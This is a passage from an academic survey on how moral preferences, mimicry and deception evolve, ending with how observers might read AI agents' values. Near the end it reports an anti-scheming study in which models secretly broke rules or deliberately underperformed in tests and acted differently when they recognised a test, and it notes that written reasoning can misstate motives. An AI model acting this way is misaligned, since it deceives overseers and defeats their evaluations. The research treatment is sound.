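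Both sides of this dispute take σ, the degree of assortativity, as given. But a habit of staying close to one's own kind may be inherited or learned. In *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, Newton (2014) lets assortativity evolve and concludes that Alger and Weibull's main result no longer holds. Behaviour is then unstable if it is Pareto inefficient or not a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Newton reaches the same conclusion in the journal version (2017).

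The prisoner's dilemma used here shows why this might happen. With a σ of 1/2, homo moralis cooperates two thirds of the time and earns 2.56. Mutants who always cooperate and deal only with each other would earn 3. But if everyone cooperated, a defector who met people at random would earn 5. If everyone defected, cooperators who dealt only with each other would do better than the defectors. Every outcome fails at least one of Newton's two tests, because the only Nash equilibrium of the fitness game is mutual defection, which is inefficient. In the coordination game where two players earn 6 each by choosing A, that outcome passes both tests.

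How much this matters depends on how easily a mutant can change its own σ. Siblings have a σ of 1/2 because of how they inherit traits from their parents, which a child can hardly change. Business partners can change whom they work with far more easily, so a fixed σ is harder to defend in their case. A mutant that wants to deal only with its own kind must also find them, which is difficult when preferences are hidden.

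*Homo Moralis* leaves out partner choice. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) focuses on it and finds two classes of preferences that can prevail when agents choose their partners. Agents in the first class are selfish within moral limits. They rank morality and self-interest in a fixed order, whereas homo moralis trades one off against the other. These preferences can lead to outcomes that are both efficient and fair.

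The second class is parochial. In a stable outcome, its members have nothing to gain from partners of other types, so they match with each other. Assortative matching therefore results from their preferences, whereas Alger and Weibull assume it.

Some altruists play inefficiently, as those with a weight of 1/3 do in the effort game. Assortment can protect them when the matching process is fixed. But if agents can choose their partners, those who play efficiently can pair up with each other and exclude these altruists.

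### Visible types and assortative matching together

People often know something about the values of those they deal with, and they tend to deal with others like themselves. The stable weight on a partner's fitness then depends on σ and on s, the slope of the partner's reply. In the effort game, we can find this weight by calculating what a mutant gains from being slightly more altruistic than residents with weight α.

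Suppose one more unit of an agent's effort adds b to its partner's fitness. An altruist stops increasing its effort when another unit would lower its own fitness by α·b.

- A resident partner sees the mutant's type and responds to each extra unit with s units of its own. The mutant gains (s − α)·b per unit.
- A fellow mutant also works harder because it is more altruistic, so each extra unit comes with one from the partner. The mutant gains (1 − α)·b per unit.

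Two mutants encourage each other, so each of them also increases its effort by 1 + s times as much as a mutant does with a resident. A mutant meets a fellow mutant with probability σ, so a small change in altruism brings no gain when

(1−σ)·(s−α) + σ·(1+s)·(1−α) = 0

Solving for α gives

α = (σ + s)/(1 + σ·s)

This equals s under random matching, and σ if the partner doesn't react. When σ is 1/2, it gives the weights of 0.77 and 0.23 mentioned earlier, because residents' replies have a slope of about 0.44 when g is 1/2 and about −0.31 when g is −1/2.

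Akdeniz and colleagues warn against concluding that visible types lead to altruism and hidden types to morality, because Alger and Weibull's 2012 paper on visible types allowed only altruists and spiteful agents of various degrees, which excluded homo moralis. The secret handshake is also still possible when types are visible, so a wider set of preferences could destabilize the paper's weights on altruism and spite.

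### Does the explanation fit humans?

If hidden preferences and assortative matching produced morality, the species with the most of both should be the most moral. Akdeniz and colleagues argue that humans don't stand out from other species in either respect. Genetic differences between human groups are about as large as those between groups of other primates. Humans do recognise more kinds of relatives than chimpanzees. Male chimpanzees cooperate more with maternal brothers than with unrelated males, but not with paternal brothers, probably because they can't reliably identify them. Human morality, however, extends to people who aren't related.

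The assumption that preferences are hidden fits humans even less well, because humans are unusually good at working out what others want. We also know our relatives and friends as individuals, and don't just guess their values from what is typical of siblings or cousins.

Culture is the best answer to this argument. Akdeniz and colleagues cite evidence that human groups differ more in culture than in genes. If people learn their values from those around them, σ could have been much higher for values than for genes. The theory can also be useful when preferences are partly visible. People can be better than chimpanzees at reading others and still often be wrong about a stranger's values. Experiments on how well people can spot a cooperator provide direct evidence on this.

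### Looking for homo moralis in the laboratory

Akdeniz and colleagues object to the evolutionary explanation for homo moralis. They don't deny that homo moralis exists, and cite a 2020 study by Miettinen, Kosfeld, Fehr and Weibull on this point. Experiments can test separately whether people have such preferences, by finding which utility function best predicts what they do.

Motives are hard to test mainly because the same choice can have several of them. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma used here, but one moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Each is equally likely to move first. Different types would reply as follows.

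| Type of second player | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Defect | Defect |
| Altruist with a weight of 0.7 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Homo moralis with a κ of 0.7 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Guilt-prone agent | Cooperate | Defect |

The altruist cooperates with a defector because doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4. Homo moralis considers its plan for both roles. Exploiting cooperators gains it 2 when it moves second, which is 1 on average. But two agents who both cooperated first and then exploited each other would average 2.5 instead of 3. With a κ of 0.7, the weighted moral loss (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35) exceeds the weighted selfish gain (0.3 × 1 = 0.3), so homo moralis returns cooperation. The moral term doesn't affect its reply to a defection, because two agents who both cooperate first never face one. Self-interest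 therefore decides that reply, and homo moralis defects.

This game separates homo moralis from the altruist but not from the guilt-prone agent. A second game, in which both players move at the same time, can separate homo moralis from the guilt-prone agent. If each player expects the other to defect, homo moralis with a κ of 0.7 still cooperates, while the guilt-prone agent defects. But the experimenter has to know what people expect, because someone who defects may be selfish, or may be guilt-prone and expect the other player to defect.

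Alger and Weibull proposed an experiment that accounts for participants' expectations. Participants would play one or more games in anonymous pairs for a few rounds, changing partners each round. They would then learn how the whole group had played, and play once more. Researchers could estimate a fixed κ for each person from these later choices, and check whether it predicted the choices better than established models of social preferences do.

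They also pointed to some existing evidence. In 1990, Bolle and Ockenfels analysed a prisoner's dilemma experiment and found that moral standards that varied from person to person explained the choices better than altruism did. Participants in other experiments often say they wanted to "do the right thing". This fits homo moralis, but people might also say it to explain a choice they made for other reasons.

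In a repeated game like Rubinstein's, where one player has to take the less profitable action, Alger and Weibull's preliminary calculations suggest that two *homo kantiensis* could randomise until their actions differed and then take turns. People in laboratory experiments do tend to take turns in such games. But people who wanted equal shares might also take turns, as might selfish people who expected their partner to stop cooperating if they didn't.

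Even a precise estimate of κ would show that people have this preference but not why they have it. They might have learned it from their parents, a religion or a school, and it might never have helped anyone to have more children or imitators. Evidence on whether it evolved would have to come from testing the theory's more specific prediction that κ equals σ, and so varies with whom people meet but not with the payoffs. Alger and Weibull suggest comparing cultures to see whether differences in behaviour match differences in assortativity.

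Testing the theory would require a measure of σ that doesn't depend on how people behave in the experiment. Researchers would also need to know which σ to measure, because preferences that evolved slowly might reflect how people met in the past. If strangers in a laboratory showed a high κ, the theory could be wrong, or they could be applying habits from the family or the village to a situation where σ is close to zero.

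## Imitation, deception and the detection of types

Homo moralis can survive without anyone recognising it, but a conscience that benefits its owner through commitment needs others to see it and respond. An agent that benefits from having a visible disposition would benefit more from only appearing to have it. In the trust game, a trustworthy trustee earns 0.6, an exploiter whom trustors recognise earns 0.3, and an exploiter who looks trustworthy earns 1.

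A mimic shows the signs of a type without sharing that type's preferences. It may show them all the time, as a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes does, and needn't know anything about whom it meets. Deception happens within a single encounter, when one player gives another a false belief about what it will do. Detection is the ability to tell types apart despite mimicry and deception, and it usually takes time or effort. Selection can act on all of these abilities, and models differ in which of them can evolve.

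### A handshake that anyone can learn

The secret handshake argument was originally about inherited strategies. In Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), mutants recognise each other by a signal that does not itself reduce their fitness, instead of by their preferences.

In the coordination game, an imitator could send the signal and then play B, as the residents do. Against a mutant who plays A, it would get 5, less than the 6 each mutant gets when two of them meet and both play A. Imitation therefore gives no advantage, so the population can move to A and stay there.

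The prisoner's dilemma turns out differently. Handshakers cooperate with each other and earn 3, while the defectors around them earn 1. But an imitator who sends the signal and then defects earns 5 from every handshaker it meets, and the handshaker earns 0. As imitators spread, the signal no longer identifies cooperators, and soon everyone is defecting again. Robson concluded that a population can reach cooperation only temporarily in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but he thought the same argument made cooperation inevitable in the end when the game is repeated.

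In their working paper *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), Wiseman and Yilankaya find that once imitators have ruined one signal, mutants with a different signal can start cooperating again, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. One would expect this if the switches are quick, so that the population spends nearly all its time waiting for the next mutant, and if imitators and new handshakes take equally long to appear. In the published version (2001), they claim only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

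In the working paper's simulations, where mutations are more frequent, cooperation can last for long periods. It does best when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection and the gain from defecting on a cooperator is small. In some cases, though, increasing that gain raises the level of cooperation.

These cycles need unused signals, because newcomers cannot recognize each other if residents already send every available signal. In Wiseman and Yilankaya's model, sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff, which probably helps keep some signals unused. When everyone who sends a signal defects, a defector does better by not sending it, so the signal falls out of use.

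### Signs that overlap

A handshaker and its imitator send the same signal. Frank was interested in signs such as blushing, which are harder to control but also less reliable, because some honest people look shifty and some cheats look honest. In his 1987 model, people therefore judge a stranger by both the sign and how common honest people are.

Suppose that 80% of trustworthy trustees and 20% of exploiters in the trust game have a reassuring manner. As before, trusting has the higher expected payoff if the trustee is more likely than not to be trustworthy.

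| Share of trustworthy people | Whom trustors trust | Trustworthy trustee earns | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Nobody | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% to 80% | People with a reassuring manner | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Above 80% | Everybody | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Trustworthy people do better in the middle range, so their share rises to 80%. Above that, honesty is so common that trustors take a chance even on people who look shifty, and exploiters do better. The population settles at 80% trustworthy people and 20% exploiters. Frank's argument ends in this kind of mixture because each type does better when it is less common.

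In the same example, if fewer than a fifth of people are trustworthy at the start, even a reassuring manner isn't enough to win anyone's trust, and selection doesn't favour either type.

### When the fakers improve

The mixture of trustworthy people and exploiters lasts only while exploiters usually fail to look reassuring. In the middle range, an exploiter who looks reassuring 30% of the time earns 0.51, compared with 0.44 for one who does so 20% of the time, so selection favours exploiters who are better at looking reassuring. Once exploiters look reassuring more than about 34% of the time, they earn more than trustworthy people, and the share of trustworthy people falls until trustors stop trusting anyone.

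Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson made this objection to the whole indirect evolutionary approach in a 2011 survey. Tightened lips may reveal what someone feels, but evolution also shaped the lips and their connection to the feeling. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they wrote, since animals mimic each other and people mislead each other about their feelings all the time. They consider the approach incomplete until its models let preferences, the signals about them and the reactions to those signals all evolve. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, summarise the worry as a possible endless cycle in which mimics copy each successful signal and a new signal then replaces it.

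Jonathan Goodman, who studies human evolution at Cambridge, simulated players who pose as cooperators and defect once they have tricked someone into cooperating. Punishing defectors still worked against these players, but he thinks theories that explain human cooperation by prosocial preferences need some revision.

The usual reply is that some signals are harder for mimics to send than for the real thing. In Ed Hopkins's 2014 model, altruistic behaviour is itself such a signal, and it gives altruists access to better partners. Gintis et al. (2001) studied people who signal a hidden quality by providing a benefit to their group. They found that honest signalling can be evolutionarily stable if the signal is sufficiently harder for low-quality people to send, and that it can spread when it starts out rare if high-quality people are neither too common nor too rare.

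In the trust game, being believed gains a trustworthy trustee 0.3 and an exploiter 0.7. An honest signal must therefore reduce a trustworthy trustee's payoff by less than 0.3 and an exploiter's by more than 0.7. A gift that costs everyone the same can't meet both conditions, although it could work in a game where honest people gain more from a good partner than cheats do. The signal can be easy for honest people to send. Not blushing takes almost no effort for someone telling the truth, and it works as a signal as long as liars find it hard to suppress a blush.

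A physical quality such as strength might well make a signal easier to send, but it is less obvious why a preference would. One solution is a signal that also commits the sender to cooperating. In Ao and Wu's model, a selfish person can copy the cooperators' visible choice only by giving up the option to defect, so copying it would not mislead others about how that person will act.

### Paying to check

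Telling honest people from cheats also takes effort, as Frank recognised, and this leads to a mixed population even if scrutiny always works. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, scrutiny guarantees a cooperator another cooperator as a partner but lowers its payoff from 3 to 2.4. Without scrutiny, it earns on average 3 times the share of cooperators in the population, which is more than 2.4 if that share is above 80%. Below 80%, cooperators therefore scrutinise their partners, so defectors meet only each other and earn 1. Above 80%, cooperators don't scrutinise, and defectors do better than they do. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's argument, concludes that a society has more defectors when detecting character takes more effort.

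Güth, Kliemt and Peleg let the ability to see types evolve alongside trustworthiness. Suppose learning the trustee's type reduces a trustor's payoff by 0.03. If most people are trustworthy, checking prevents a loss of 0.3 when the trustee is an exploiter and has no benefit otherwise. Checking therefore raises the trustor's average payoff only if exploiters make up more than a tenth of the population.

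If everyone is trustworthy, nobody checks, and a rare exploiter earns 1 while trustworthy people earn 0.6. Exploiters therefore multiply, and once they exceed a tenth of the population, checking becomes worthwhile. At the balance point, a tenth of people are exploiters and about 57% of trustors check. As before, the two kinds of trustee do equally well at that rate of checking. The population may circle around this point instead of settling there, because exploiters keep increasing until enough trustors check, and trustors keep checking until exploiters are rare again.

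A greater temptation to exploit trust leads more trustors to check, but it doesn't change the share of exploiters at the balance point. If exploiting trust brought 2 instead of 1, 82% of trustors would check, and exploiters would still be a tenth of the population. A higher cost of checking raises the share of exploiters. At a cost of 0.06, they would be a fifth of the population, and above 0.15, trustors would never gain by checking.

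Trust may also fail to start. When fewer than one in ten people are trustworthy, looking for them is not worthwhile, so trustors neither check nor trust.

In a model by Florian Gauer and Christoph Kuzmics, two people in a conflict don't know each other's preferences at first. During the encounter, each can choose to make a mental effort to learn the other's preferences, and the other doesn't see this choice. When the effort required is small but not zero, players in equilibrium sometimes make it and sometimes don't. This suggests that a population with fully visible preferences is unlikely to stay that way if reading others takes any effort at all.

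### Deception as a costly skill

Most models of visible preferences fix in advance how often people see each other's types. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, take what they call a first step towards explaining that frequency. In their model, a type has two parts, a utility function and a level of sophistication, which is a whole number from 1 upwards. Level 1 doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more than the one below. The reduction could come from the energy that a larger brain uses, or from time spent learning to manipulate people instead of learning a trade.

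Two players meet at random. If they have the same level of sophistication, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences define. If their levels differ, the more sophisticated player has some chance of deceiving the other. If no deception occurs, they play as they would at equal levels.

In this model, a successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses a best reply to that belief, so the deceiver can bring about any action that is a best reply to some belief.

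Heller and Mohlin define stability much as Dekel and colleagues do, except that they allow newcomers of several types at once. Two newcomers can then take different roles, so Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient only if no other pair of actions, whether the same or different, gives the two players a higher total payoff.

Heller and Mohlin show that in any game without coincidences among its payoffs, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even though deception can make recognition unreliable.

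1. Suppose that some type does badly against its own kind. Mutants with the same level can then invade by the secret handshake. Players of equal level always see each other's preferences, so this works however easy it is to deceive those below.
2. Suppose instead that two types each play efficiently with their own kind but badly with each other. Whichever becomes slightly more common meets its own kind more often and pulls ahead, so the mix can't last.
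3. If everyone takes the same efficient action, sophistication brings no advantage. Mutants who behave the same way at level 1 save the cost and take over.

A stable population therefore consists entirely of unsophisticated people who play efficiently. Whether such a population can resist deceivers is a separate question, and its answer depends on two numbers. The deviation gain g is the most that one player could add to its own fitness by departing from the efficient action while the other sticks to it. The effective cost of deception c is the lowest value, over all levels n above 1, of

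(cost of level n) / (chance that level n deceives level 1)

In games with a punishing action, the efficient outcome can be stable exactly when g is no greater than c. A punishing action keeps the other player's payoff below the efficient payoff whatever that player does. Examples are defection in the prisoner's dilemma and flooding the market when firms compete in quantities.

### Cooperation among potential deceivers

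In the prisoner's dilemma used here, mutual cooperation is efficient, because it gives the pair a total of 6, against 5 when only one defects. The deviation gain is 2, since a defector gets 5 from a cooperator instead of 3. Suppose that the levels have these costs and chances of success:

| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Cost divided by chance | Fitness among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
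| 1 | 0 | none | – | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The effective cost of deception is 2.4, which is above 2, so cooperation can be stable. For example, a level-3 mutant earns 5 half the time and at most 3 otherwise, an average of at most 4. Subtracting the 1.2 cost of level 3 leaves at most 2.8. If level 3 cost only 0.9, the effective cost of deception would fall to 1.8, and the same mutant could earn 3.1 and invade.

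The residents who support cooperation are like the earlier agents with a guilt of exactly 2, who cooperate only if they are certain that the other player will. They do not cooperate with an undisguised defector, but a deceiver makes them certain that it will cooperate and then defects.

If the ability to deceive reduces fitness too little, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome, because the handshake still rules out mutual defection. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle between times when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and times when several levels of deceptive ability coexist and play is inefficient. In the coordination game, nobody can gain by deviating when both play A, so that outcome is stable however little the ability to deceive reduces fitness.

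### When sophistication is wasted

Different levels can coexist in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Heller and Mohlin's example is rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Players of equal level choose at random and average zero. When levels differ, the higher-level player tricks the other into playing rock and wins with paper.

Suppose that being at level 2 lowers a person's payoff by 1 and lets them always deceive level 1, and that being at level 3 lowers it by more than 2. If a tenth of the population is at level 1, those people lose to the other nine tenths and average −0.9. People at level 2 win the tenth of their encounters that are with level 1 and average zero against each other, which gives them 0.1, or −0.9 after subtracting the 1 for being at level 2. This population is stable, although everyone would average zero if the whole population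 were at level 1.

According to a long-standing hypothesis, human intelligence grew out of this kind of contest, in which people gained by being cleverer than others. A model whose stable populations are mostly at the lowest level seems to contradict it. Heller and Mohlin answer that people play many games, including some with no stable outcome and some like rock-paper-scissors, so different levels could coexist and keep changing.

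### How much depends on the undeceived

Deception can't keep inefficient outcomes stable in this model, even when its fitness penalty is small, because players of the same level see each other's types perfectly. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on this assumption, and they also relax it by letting players who aren't deceiving each other see each other's types only with probability p. For any p above zero, the most sophisticated residents must still play efficiently in a somewhat weaker sense. But the prisoner's dilemma has no stable outcome when p is between 0 and 1, however large the fitness penalty for deception. Dekel and colleagues' test gave the same result without any deception, so deception isn't necessary for cooperation to fail.

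Discriminating preferences, however, give residents a reason to be sophisticated themselves. When types are visible except to victims of deception, an outcome in which everyone takes the same action is then stable if three conditions hold. First, all residents have the same level of sophistication. Second, maintaining that level reduces their fitness by less than the difference between what they earn and their minmax payoff, which is the most that punished outsiders can get. Third, deceiving someone of that level takes more fitness than it brings in.

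When level 3 reduces an agent's payoff by 0.9, naive cooperators can't survive. Residents at level 3 who cooperate only with their own type get a net payoff of 2.1. A naive newcomer avoids the 0.9 loss, but the residents defect against it, so it gets about 1. A level-4 newcomer loses 1.8 more to its level than the residents do. If it deceives them half the time, it gains only 1, so it fails as well. Everyone therefore gives up 0.9 for vigilance although nobody is cheating. If preferences depended only on outcomes, a naive mutant that behaved like the residents would have outcompeted them by avoiding that loss.

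Some of the model's assumptions are extreme. A single number measures both how well people deceive and how well they avoid being deceived, though a good liar could be a poor judge of others. Victims also never learn to distrust a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin argue that every liar tells a different story, so nobody sees enough similar cases to learn from. That seems more plausible when deceivers are rare than when they make up most of the population. The condition for stable cooperation concerns rare deceivers, so this doubt affects it less than it affects the account of what happens after cooperation fails. Heller and Mohlin also expect their stable outcomes to survive if deception is weaker than they assume, since deceivers would then gain less.

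### How well people spot a cooperator

All these models depend on how accurately people read each other. Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan measured this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Subjects talked in groups of three for half an hour, then each played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. They cooperated in 73.7% of 198 decisions. Their predictions were right 80.7% of the time when they expected cooperation and 56.8% of the time when they expected defection. Random predictions of defection would have been right 26.3% of the time, less than half as often.

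That is well above chance, but the predictions overall were only slightly more accurate than always predicting cooperation, with about 76% correct compared with 74%. Subjects expected cooperation from 89% of the cooperators and about 60% of the defectors. At those rates, and with the trust game payoffs used here, exploiters would do better than trustworthy people whenever trustors rely on the sign. If exploiting trust brought 0.7 instead of 1, trustworthy people would do slightly better. Half an hour of conversation also lets people make promises or come to like each other, so the subjects may have been judging how the conversation had gone rather than their partners' characters.

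Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a television game show that ended in a prisoner's dilemma for real money. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), viewers estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. Viewers correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who had volunteered a promise. Contestants on the show had a strong incentive to seem trustworthy, so it matches the theory more closely than most laboratory studies do.

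Results from photographs are weaker and less consistent. Jean-François Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys reported in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* (2013) that people could pick up some information about trustworthiness from strangers' faces. More intelligent people were no better at it, and it took no noticeable effort. People did worse when the pictures also showed hair and clothing, yet they preferred to use those pictures. But when Bastian Jaeger and colleagues tested this again in 2022, in two studies with about 400 students, neither decisions to trust nor paid predictions were related to how trustworthy the people in the photographs had been, and cropping the pictures made no difference.

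In a 2017 review, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys concluded that people detect cooperators with small but real accuracy after meeting them or watching them on video, and have a harder time with still pictures. Nearly all this evidence concerns strangers, and for them the measured accuracy fits Frank's overlapping signs better than the full visibility assumed in many of the models. People who have known each other for years have much more evidence to judge by, and most dealings in small communities are between such people.

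## What it means to read an AI agent's values

People judge strangers by their face, their manner or half an hour of conversation, but they can inspect much more of an AI agent. Its developer may publish the rules it should follow, its owner can copy it and run it again, and it may write out its reasoning before it acts. Still, a preference has commitment value only if others can see it and it governs what the agent does when the choice matters.

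Most current agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. An agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and on the prompt (the text the model receives, including the operator's instructions). An observer might learn an agent's identity (which model it is), its plan (what it will do in a given situation) or its preference (how it ranks outcomes). Of these, only the preference would let the observer predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has seen it act.

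### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that they do. They repeatedly gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that a model chooses x over y with probability

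Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More capable models fitted this better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, got weaker results with a different test. In October 2024 he asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The models answered freely in one round, then had to pick one of 100 ready-made sets of answers in each of 160 more rounds. A constraint like a shopper's budget limited these sets, so moving one answer meant giving way on another. Seror measured how severely each model's choices contradicted each other and compared the result with those of 1,000 simulated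 random choosers given the same options.

Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and nine were more consistent than 90%. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95% threshold and about four the 90% threshold. So some models probably did have consistent preferences, but for the other 30 the test can't rule out random choice. The test was also hard to pass, because the 100 options often left out the answers a consistent model would have chosen.

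A ranking of fixed statements may also fail to extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had 16 model configurations compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. On average, the configurations kept the full order in only 59.5% of cases, although they picked the better version 97.3% of the time when comparing two versions directly.

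A single dip anywhere along the seven steps counts as a failure on this test, although most of the curves rose overall. But a model that ignores the improvements and always gives the same answer passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80.1%, but its curves were also unusually flat, so part of its score may come from insensitivity to the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that letting a model reason before answering can make it more or less consistent. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found.

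### From stated preferences to behaviour

Selection acts on preferences only through the actions they cause, so a model's consistent answers matter here only if they predict its behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models ranked outcomes, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

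Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work models did for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. Models did do worse work when winning would fund something generally harmful. Judges preferred that work only 40.5% of the time over work done under a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. The models' aversion to harm therefore affected their work, but their rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies did not.

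*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Persistence and quality are different measures of effort, so both results could be right.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares three mid-sized models' answers with their behaviour in games. The models completed 15 choice tasks that measure preferences, ten established and five designed for the study. They also played a public-goods game, a game of managing a shared resource, and a game in which players must contribute enough to avoid a collective loss. For each setting, the paper estimates how much weight a model put on its own money, its partner's money, inequality and the environment, allowing for short-sightedness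 and random errors.

In the choice tasks, all three models weighted their partner's money about as much as their own, which in this theory's terms makes them altruists with α of about 1. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner was close to zero, as it would be for a payoff maximiser, so their answers in the choice tasks were a very poor guide to how they played.

An agent's behaviour in one game was a better guide to its behaviour in another than its answers to direct questions were. A model of the agent's preferences and errors, fitted to one game, usually predicted its choices in a different game at least as well as assuming that it perfectly followed the preferences in its instructions. So these agents have dispositions that carry over between games, even if their answers don't reveal them.

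Those dispositions also depend heavily on the prompt. The estimated share of a model's concern that went to its partner averaged 5% across the games when Abels and colleagues instructed the model to care only about itself, and 93% when they instructed it to care only about the partner. A type in the theory's sense is therefore a model together with its prompt. Even that combination may not correspond to one fixed utility function, because instructions to care only about the environment produced an environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-loss game but 0.423 in the shared-resource game.

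### What each channel reveals

| Channel | Mainly reveals | Who can read it | How it can mislead | After an update or a new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Intended behaviour | Anyone | The model may not follow it | Only fixed rules are meant to survive a new prompt |
| Agent Card | Identity | Other agents | It leaves out the operator's instructions | It can show a new version but not a new prompt |
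| Source code or weights | Plan, if the reader can work it out or run a copy | Developers, or anyone if they are public | The running system may differ | The reader needs the new version and the prompt |
| Internal representations | Possibly preference | People with access to the weights | They may predict answers but not actions | Researchers must measure them again |
| Written reasoning | Plan, sometimes preference | Usually the developer or operator | It can omit or misstate what drove a choice | The model writes it afresh each time |
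| Past behaviour | Plan, and preference by inference | Past partners and anyone with records | The agent may have behaved well only because others were watching | The record may describe a different type |
| Style of writing | Identity | Anyone who sees the output | Readers can guess wrong | It may survive a new prompt without revealing it |

Developers' specifications differ in how much behaviour they fix. Ao and Wu point out that OpenAI's Model Spec has rules that neither developers nor users can override, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has "hard constraints", while both leave other behaviour adjustable. Google lets developers change how strictly its models filter harassment or sexual content but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Only the fixed rules could work as a commitment, and only if the model follows them. How hard an agent bargains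 for its user is probably something an operator can adjust.

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to provide an Agent Card. The card describes the agent's identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements, but Ao and Wu note that it doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. They also cite studies in which models had persistent stylistic habits that can reveal which model wrote a text, though not with certainty.

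In the trust game, recognising an agent's model doesn't reveal the agent's type if operators can choose whether it rewards trust. Suppose everyone uses the same model, and 80% of operators instruct it to reward trust while the rest instruct it to exploit trust. A trustor who recognises the model expects 0.48 from trusting and 0.3 from refusing, and so trusts every agent. Agents that reward trust then earn 0.6, while those that exploit it earn 1. If the developer instead made rewarding trust a rule that operators couldn't change, recognising the model would reveal a binding disposition.

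A reader who has the weights can run a copy of the model and see what it does. But the copy behaves like the original only if the reader also has the prompt, the tools and whatever the agent has stored from earlier work. Mazeika and colleagues report that models also represent utility internally, in patterns of activity that track how they rank outcomes. Reading these patterns could avoid some of the problems with asking questions. However, a pattern that predicts a model's answers in forced choices has the same weakness as the answers, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to test it against behaviour.

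Unlike past behaviour, an agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But a model's account of its own choices isn't always informative. In Seror's study, one model said a choice was "just a random selection" because it had no personal preferences, but in another round it said its choice assumed that the user shared its moral values and preferences. At least one of these explanations must be wrong about whether the model has preferences.

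Test results are a form of past behaviour, and they are less reliable if the agent can tell that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the drop could therefore come from better recognition of tests rather than a changed disposition.

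In this case the written reasoning helped researchers interpret the behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI warn that it helps less as models stop reasoning in ordinary English.

### Programs that read each other

A reader who knows an agent's preferences still has to work out what it will do. Two guilt-prone agents who see each other's preferences may both cooperate or both defect, since both outcomes are equilibria. A program, by contrast, specifies an action for every opponent.

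In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing their own. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces such programs back to earlier work by McAfee in 1984 and Rubinstein in 1998.

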